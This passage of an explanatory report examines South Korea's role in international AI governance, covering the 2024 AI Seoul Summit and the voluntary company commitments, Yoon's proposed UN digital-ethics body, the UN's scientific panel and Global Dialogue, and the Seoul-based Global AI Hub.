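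The similarities are also not good evidence that Yoon's speech influenced the text. Almost any government would endorse closing digital divides and reducing risk, and the Bletchley Declaration had already called for cooperation on inclusive AI. The text omits the points that would have identified the Paris speech as a source.

### Korean and British accounts of the summit

Korean officials presented the summit as an achievement of Yoon's agenda. Wang Yun-jong, a deputy national security adviser, said South Korea's role as host showed that the world had recognised both Yoon's "series of digital and AI initiatives" and the strength of Korean technology companies. Daum's *Korea, Britain to co-host global AI safety summit this week*, which quotes him, lists the New York and Paris initiatives and the Digital Bill of Rights as background. After the ministers' session, Cho said South Korea had given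 the many international initiatives a unified direction, and Lee Jong-ho hoped for a "Seoul Effect", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Promoting Low-Power AI Semiconductors"… 'Seoul Ministerial Statement' Adopted*.

British ministers, by contrast, emphasised Britain's role. Donelan spoke of the "Bletchley Effect", of an inaugural summit she had "spearheaded", and of the "leading role" Britain would continue to play. Sunak credited the new network to the safety institute Britain had launched six months earlier. Lee himself had said in April that South Korea "takes the baton from the UK".

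The Korean account is most convincing on the agenda. *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, says the summit added innovation and inclusivity to a series that had concentrated on safety. Both are prominent in the Digital Bill of Rights, but innovation was not among the Paris principles, and Britain also called it a particular focus of its own approach to AI. The clearest Korean contribution to the wording concerns low-power AI chips, which have little to do with digital norms. Lee had promoted them at Bletchley Park, and in Seoul the ministers encouraged developers to use them.

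The British account is better on the method. The safety institutes, the company commitments and the scientific report on AI risk all built on work that had begun at or before Bletchley Park. The network of institutes also differs from the organisation Yoon had proposed, which would have written common rules. Each institute belongs to its own government, and the institutes compare tests and findings, which governments may use or ignore. The network and Yoon's organisation could coexist, as he seems to have assumed in 2023, but in Seoul governments took up only the network.

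### Voluntary commitments and their critics

Critics thought the results were too weak. Geoffrey Cain, policy director of the Tech Integrity Project, told The Washington Times (2024) that "voluntary pledges from companies" would not solve such an enormous problem. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada said the results lacked clear regulatory targets and specific plans or criteria for assessing safety. It added that South Korea's AI bill had failed to pass before the summit, which showed how hard it is to turn principles into law. CSIS saw some merit in the complaint that the wider agenda had diluted what made the Bletchley summit distinctive.

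The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* presents the case for the company commitments through quotes the government selected. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected the commitments to speed up work on shared standards and help the public judge whether each company was doing enough. Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto valued their flexibility in a fast-changing field. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, which signed the commitments, said they laid a foundation for domestic regulation. Even Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who led the scientific report, said that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them.

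Voluntary commitments can also bring in parties that a binding agreement might not. Zhipu signed although the Chinese government did not join the ministers' statement. The criticism of vagueness applies more to the Declaration than to the company commitments, which had a deadline and a list of what each framework must contain. Their weakness is enforcement, since a company breaks no law if it sets its threshold too high or ignores it. Yoon had at least addressed that problem in Paris by demanding sanctions.

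India hosted the 2026 summit and handed the series over to Switzerland, according to *Switzerland to Host 2027 World AI Summit in Geneva* (2026). La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) gives the dates of the next summit as 21 and 22 June 2027. The ten-member network of safety institutes took the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The network met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guidance on best practice, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes as support for outside evaluators of AI models.

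## The proposed international body and the United Nations, 2023 to 2026

On 20 September 2023, three months after the Sorbonne speech, Yoon raised the proposed body at the UN General Assembly, whose member governments would have had to create it. According to the UN's published English text, he said he had proposed an organisation "under the UN to discuss and set forth rules regarding digital ethics". In the English text of the Sorbonne speech, he had asked the UN only to lead the search for a consensus.

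Yoon also promised that South Korea would host a Global AI Forum to support the creation of the organisation, and that it would work closely with the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, which Guterres was then setting up. He did not mention sanctions. He stressed the danger of fake news, which he said could put freedom and the market economy at risk. He ended by promoting Busan's Expo bid.

The press made Yoon's proposal sound stronger than it was. *Korea calls for UN to regulate AI* (2023), a report from the news agency AFP in The Korea Times, described him as "calling for the formation of a U.N. body to regulate the digital sphere". Yoon had spoken only of discussing and setting rules, whereas a regulator normally supervises companies and can act against them.

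### What the ministries did next

The day after the Paris speech, the Ministry of Science and ICT said it would follow up by taking part in the UN talks on the Global Digital Compact and by working with international organisations to promote "a global discussion body for digital norms", Asia Business Daily reported. The UN talks were open to all members and had their own agenda, so joining them did not commit anyone to Yoon's proposed organisation.

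The foreign ministry held the promised forum in May 2024, alongside the AI Seoul Summit. Cho cited the Paris speech in his opening remarks, which also show how widely South Korea's diplomats had spread their efforts. He named the OECD, the G20, the Global Partnership on AI and the UN, as well as a democracy summit South Korea had co-hosted in March and a military AI conference it would host in September.

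South Korea appears never to have submitted a draft statute or General Assembly resolution for the organisation, or to have published a list of states that supported it. Any member state can submit a draft resolution, so procedure was not the obstacle. The more likely reason is that the government never settled the questions a draft would have had to answer, such as who could join and who would pay. By September 2024, UN members had also agreed on other institutions for AI, which left less room for the one South Korea had proposed.

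### Other proposals of 2023

Several people called for an international AI body in 2023, and Yoon's proposal was among the least specific. In May, a month before the Paris speech, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. The IAEA inspects nuclear sites to check that states do not divert civilian material to weapons. They proposed an international authority that could inspect AI projects above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits and restrict the use of the resulting systems. It would not regulate less capable systems.

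Guterres said on 12 June that he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only member states could create one. In July he told the Security Council that the UN's climate panel and its civil aviation agency, ICAO, were also possible models. The three bodies have very different powers. The climate panel assesses research and makes no rules. ICAO sets standards that governments apply through their own laws, and it cannot fine an airline.

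ICAO is the closest match for what Yoon described, if he meant to leave sanctions to national authorities. But ICAO regulates one industry, and Yoon wanted rules for digital technology in general. OpenAI's leaders, by contrast, had wanted a body with strong powers over a handful of projects.

According to AFP's sources, Sunak wanted a future global AI regulator to have its headquarters in London. Yoon did not say where the organisation he proposed should be based.

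### One body or many

The best argument for a central body is that most countries had no part in the existing arrangements. In its final report, the High-Level Advisory Body on AI looked at seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries had joined all of them, while 118 had joined none, most of them in the global South. A body with UN-wide membership would give those countries a say. It could also spare companies from conflicting rules and make it harder for a country to attract developers by keeping its rules lax.

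The case for a network of existing organisations starts from the variety of uses for AI. The World Health Organization (WHO) knows more about medical software than a new digital ethics agency would, and the International Labour Organization (ILO) knows more about automated hiring. Such agencies can issue guidance under their existing mandates, without waiting years for a treaty. But a network can leave some problems outside every agency's mandate, and it lets governments turn to whichever agency is most lenient.

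*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), by Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp, warns that central bodies can be slow to adapt and that demanding obligations tend to put states off joining. The second warning applies to Yoon's proposal because he wanted both strict sanctions and a consensus led by the UN. He could have pursued strict rules with a few willing countries, or mild ones with nearly all countries.

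There is also a practical objection to copying the IAEA, which is that its inspectors can measure uranium, but anyone who obtains a trained AI model can copy it like any other file. Supporters of inspection reply that training the most capable models takes large data centres full of specialised chips, which are hard to hide. That reply is reasonable for OpenAI's proposal but much weaker for Yoon's, since people can produce fake news with small models on ordinary computers.

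### What the UN created

Guterres appointed the 39 members of the High-Level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023. They included Ko Haksoo, then head of South Korea's data protection authority. Members served in a personal capacity, so his seat did not make him an advocate for Yoon's plan.

The group published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. It recommended an international scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat, along with a fund and other help for countries with little AI capacity. The group considered an international AI agency but decided not to recommend one at that stage, preferring to wait for stronger evidence of danger. Yoon had wanted his organisation without delay. The group said that states might need an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious and more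 concentrated.

UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact a few days later, on 22 September 2024. It covers digital divides, the digital economy, online safety, data and AI, so it comes closer to the breadth of the Paris principles than the UN's other new arrangements. Guterres had proposed a compact in 2021, before Yoon's initiative, so the breadth was not Yoon's doing. The compact is not legally binding. On AI, governments promised to establish a scientific panel and start a dialogue, but not to create an organisation to write rules.

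The General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts serve for three years in a personal capacity. Each year they summarise research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects in a report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so they can describe a danger but not tell governments what to do about it. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

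The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments discuss AI with companies, researchers and civil society. The first took place in Geneva in July 2026. Under the 2025 resolution, each meeting's formal outcome is a non-binding summary by its co-chairs.

| | The proposed body of 2023 | Scientific panel | Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-making | Would set rules on digital ethics | None; a yearly report | None; a summary by the co-chairs |
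| Sanctions | Yoon wanted them but named no enforcer | None | None |
| Scope | All digital technology | AI outside the military | AI outside the military |
| Membership | Not specified | 40 individual experts | All UN members, with others taking part |

The UN's institutions are thus weaker than the proposed body on rules and sanctions, and narrower in scope. Unlike that body, however, they exist, and every government can take part in the Dialogue. Even this modest arrangement met resistance. In September 2025 President Lee Jae Myung chaired a Security Council debate on AI, where Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, rejected any attempt by international bodies to establish centralised control over AI. A rule-making organisation with sanctions would have faced a stronger version of the same objection.

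The idea of a new organisation outlasted Yoon's proposal. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as a possible headquarters.

### The Global AI Hub

Under Lee, South Korea has focused on bringing UN agencies' AI work to the country. On 10 March 2026, Prime Minister Kim Min-seok convened a government task force to create and host a platform for coordinating AI matters across UN agencies, according to MLex's *South Korea to initiate, host platform to coordinate AI issues* (2026). A week later, in Geneva, the Ministry of Science and ICT signed a letter of intent with six UN agencies: the ILO, the WHO, the International Organization for Migration, the ITU, the World Food Programme and the UN Development Programme.

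The letter is not binding. It records that the agencies are willing to cooperate, and it leaves governance, structure and funding to later talks, as Diplomacy Beyond's *South Korea Signs Letter of Intent with Six UN Agencies* (2026) explains.

On 21 May 2026 the government launched the Global AI Hub in Seoul with nine organisations. The UN's environment, refugee and children's agencies had joined the original six. Five development banks, including the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank, also took part. Digital Today lists three roles for the hub:

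- helping developing countries adopt AI, through policy advice, technical standards and guidelines
- arranging for organisations and countries to share data, models and results
- building AI tools and trying them out on real problems, such as climate change, health, food and refugees

The finance minister, Koo Yun-cheol, wanted to link the hub to a separate centre for the development banks, which could pay for projects once the agencies had identified a need and tested a solution. The World Bank had already opened an AI centre in Songdo, a district of Incheon, in December 2025. Doreen Bogdan-Martin, the head of the ITU, called initiatives like the hub "essential to ensuring AI serves everyone, everywhere", according to the ITU's *Launch of the Global AI Hub* (2026).

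The word "launch" was premature, because the hub still had no site. *'글로벌 AI 허브' 입지 선정 시동…전국 지자체 유치 경쟁 본격화* (박, 2026) reports that the government had obtained 500 million won (about $330,000) in April to choose one, with the Ministry of Science and ICT and NIA in charge. *인천시, '글로벌 AI 허브' 유치 본격화…다음달 16일 AI 협의체 출범* (김, 2026) reports that, as of late November, Incheon expected the government to open the contest in December, take proposals in January and choose a site around February 2027. This timetable is the city's forecast, not a government announcement. The article describes the hub as a campus where staff from international organisations would work.

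### Why the hub is not the proposed body

The hub's partners are agencies, banks and the host government. They have no authority to write rules on digital ethics for the world's governments or to demand penalties for companies that break them. The standards and guidelines in the launch plan are meant to help developing countries use AI. Most of the planned work is practical, and the plan does not cover digital assets, compensation for data or most of the other subjects of the Paris principles.

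Some descriptions of the hub resemble the 2023 proposal. Park Chan-dae, the mayor of Incheon, called it a UN-affiliated platform "to establish global AI standards and ethical norms" and share technology with developing countries, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Incheon City Holds Meeting of International Organization Representatives* (2026). He was campaigning for Incheon to host it, so he had reason to make it sound important. 홍 (2026), in *류제명 "한국, 국제기구·은행·산학계 잇는 ‘글로벌 AI 허브’ 구축*, also lists leadership on global AI norms among the hub's purposes, but describes the hub as more than a single international organisation.

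Kim Dong-hwan, head of the Korean AI company 42Maru, argued in ETNews' *[AI와 디지털전환] 유엔 글로벌 AI 허브, 대한민국이 설계하는 'AI 시대의 제네바'* (2026) that South Korea should use the hub to discuss with other countries ethical principles, safety tests and the management of high-impact AI. He also wanted it to help Korean companies enter public projects abroad, and warned that without ties to domestic industry it might remain a diplomatic symbol.

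The hub could influence norms indirectly, because joint work in South Korea might shape the technical standards the ITU develops and the guidance the WHO issues on AI in health. Governments would still decide whether to follow them.

Accounts of the hub do not trace it to Yoon. The Asia Business Daily's *Fierce Competition for the AI Hub Amid Rival Bids* (2026), the most detailed history, begins in 2024, when Lee, then opposition leader, told the lawmaker Cha Ji-ho to develop an AI strategy. Cha's party set up a committee that November, and he and Kim Woo-chang, a professor who later became Lee's AI policy secretary, drafted a plan for an alliance of UN agencies. According to the newspaper, Cha worked on the strategy at night after attending rallies for Yoon's impeachment during the day.

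After Lee took office, leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit in Gyeongju in November 2025 agreed to establish a regional AI centre in South Korea. Kim then suggested bringing other international organisations' AI work there. According to the newspaper, seven countries competed for the hub, some offering much more money, and the Korean team won with a plan for a shared platform on which each agency would later build its own projects. UN agencies were short of AI specialists and had lost American funding.

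This history relies on officials and politicians close to Lee, who probably would not want to share credit with Yoon. But they describe a specific sequence of events that starts with Lee's party and ends with the hub, and the Paris speech is not part of it. The Ministry of Science and ICT, which handled the follow-up to Paris, now works on the hub, and NIA, which helped draft the Digital Bill of Rights, is helping to choose the hub's site. Officials may have carried ideas from one project to the other, though nobody involved has said so.

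The two governments shared a commercial motive. Yoon's spokesman had hoped that international norms would protect South Korea from disadvantage, and Cha expected that designing global standards with UN agencies would create opportunities for Korean AI companies.

### South Korea's role in the 2027 Dialogue

South Korea now comes closest to international rule-making through the UN's own forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. On 16 October 2026 the president of the General Assembly named Cha Ji-hoon, South Korea's ambassador to the UN, as co-chair of the next Dialogue, according to The Korea Herald's *S. Korea's UN envoy named co-chair of global AI governance dialogue* (2026). He will lead the preparations with Mutryce Agatha Williams, the ambassador of Saint Kitts and Nevis. The meeting will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to EconoTimes' *South Korean Envoy Named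 Co-Chair of 2027 U.N. AI Governance Dialogue* (2026).

The ambassador had already been involved in the process in February 2026, when his mission joined Kenya, Britain and the UN Foundation, a charity that supports the UN, in hosting an event on the scientific panel and the first Dialogue. He argued there for an inclusive approach based on human rights, and for UN efforts that complement one another, according to the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea's *Amb. Cha at "Multilateral AI Diplomacy"* (2026).

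The 2025 resolution gives the co-chairs of the second Dialogue a larger task than their predecessors had. They must also consult governments and try to reach common understandings on the priorities for AI governance, to be used in a review of the Global Digital Compact. Any understandings would not be binding, and the co-chairs can record only what governments will accept.
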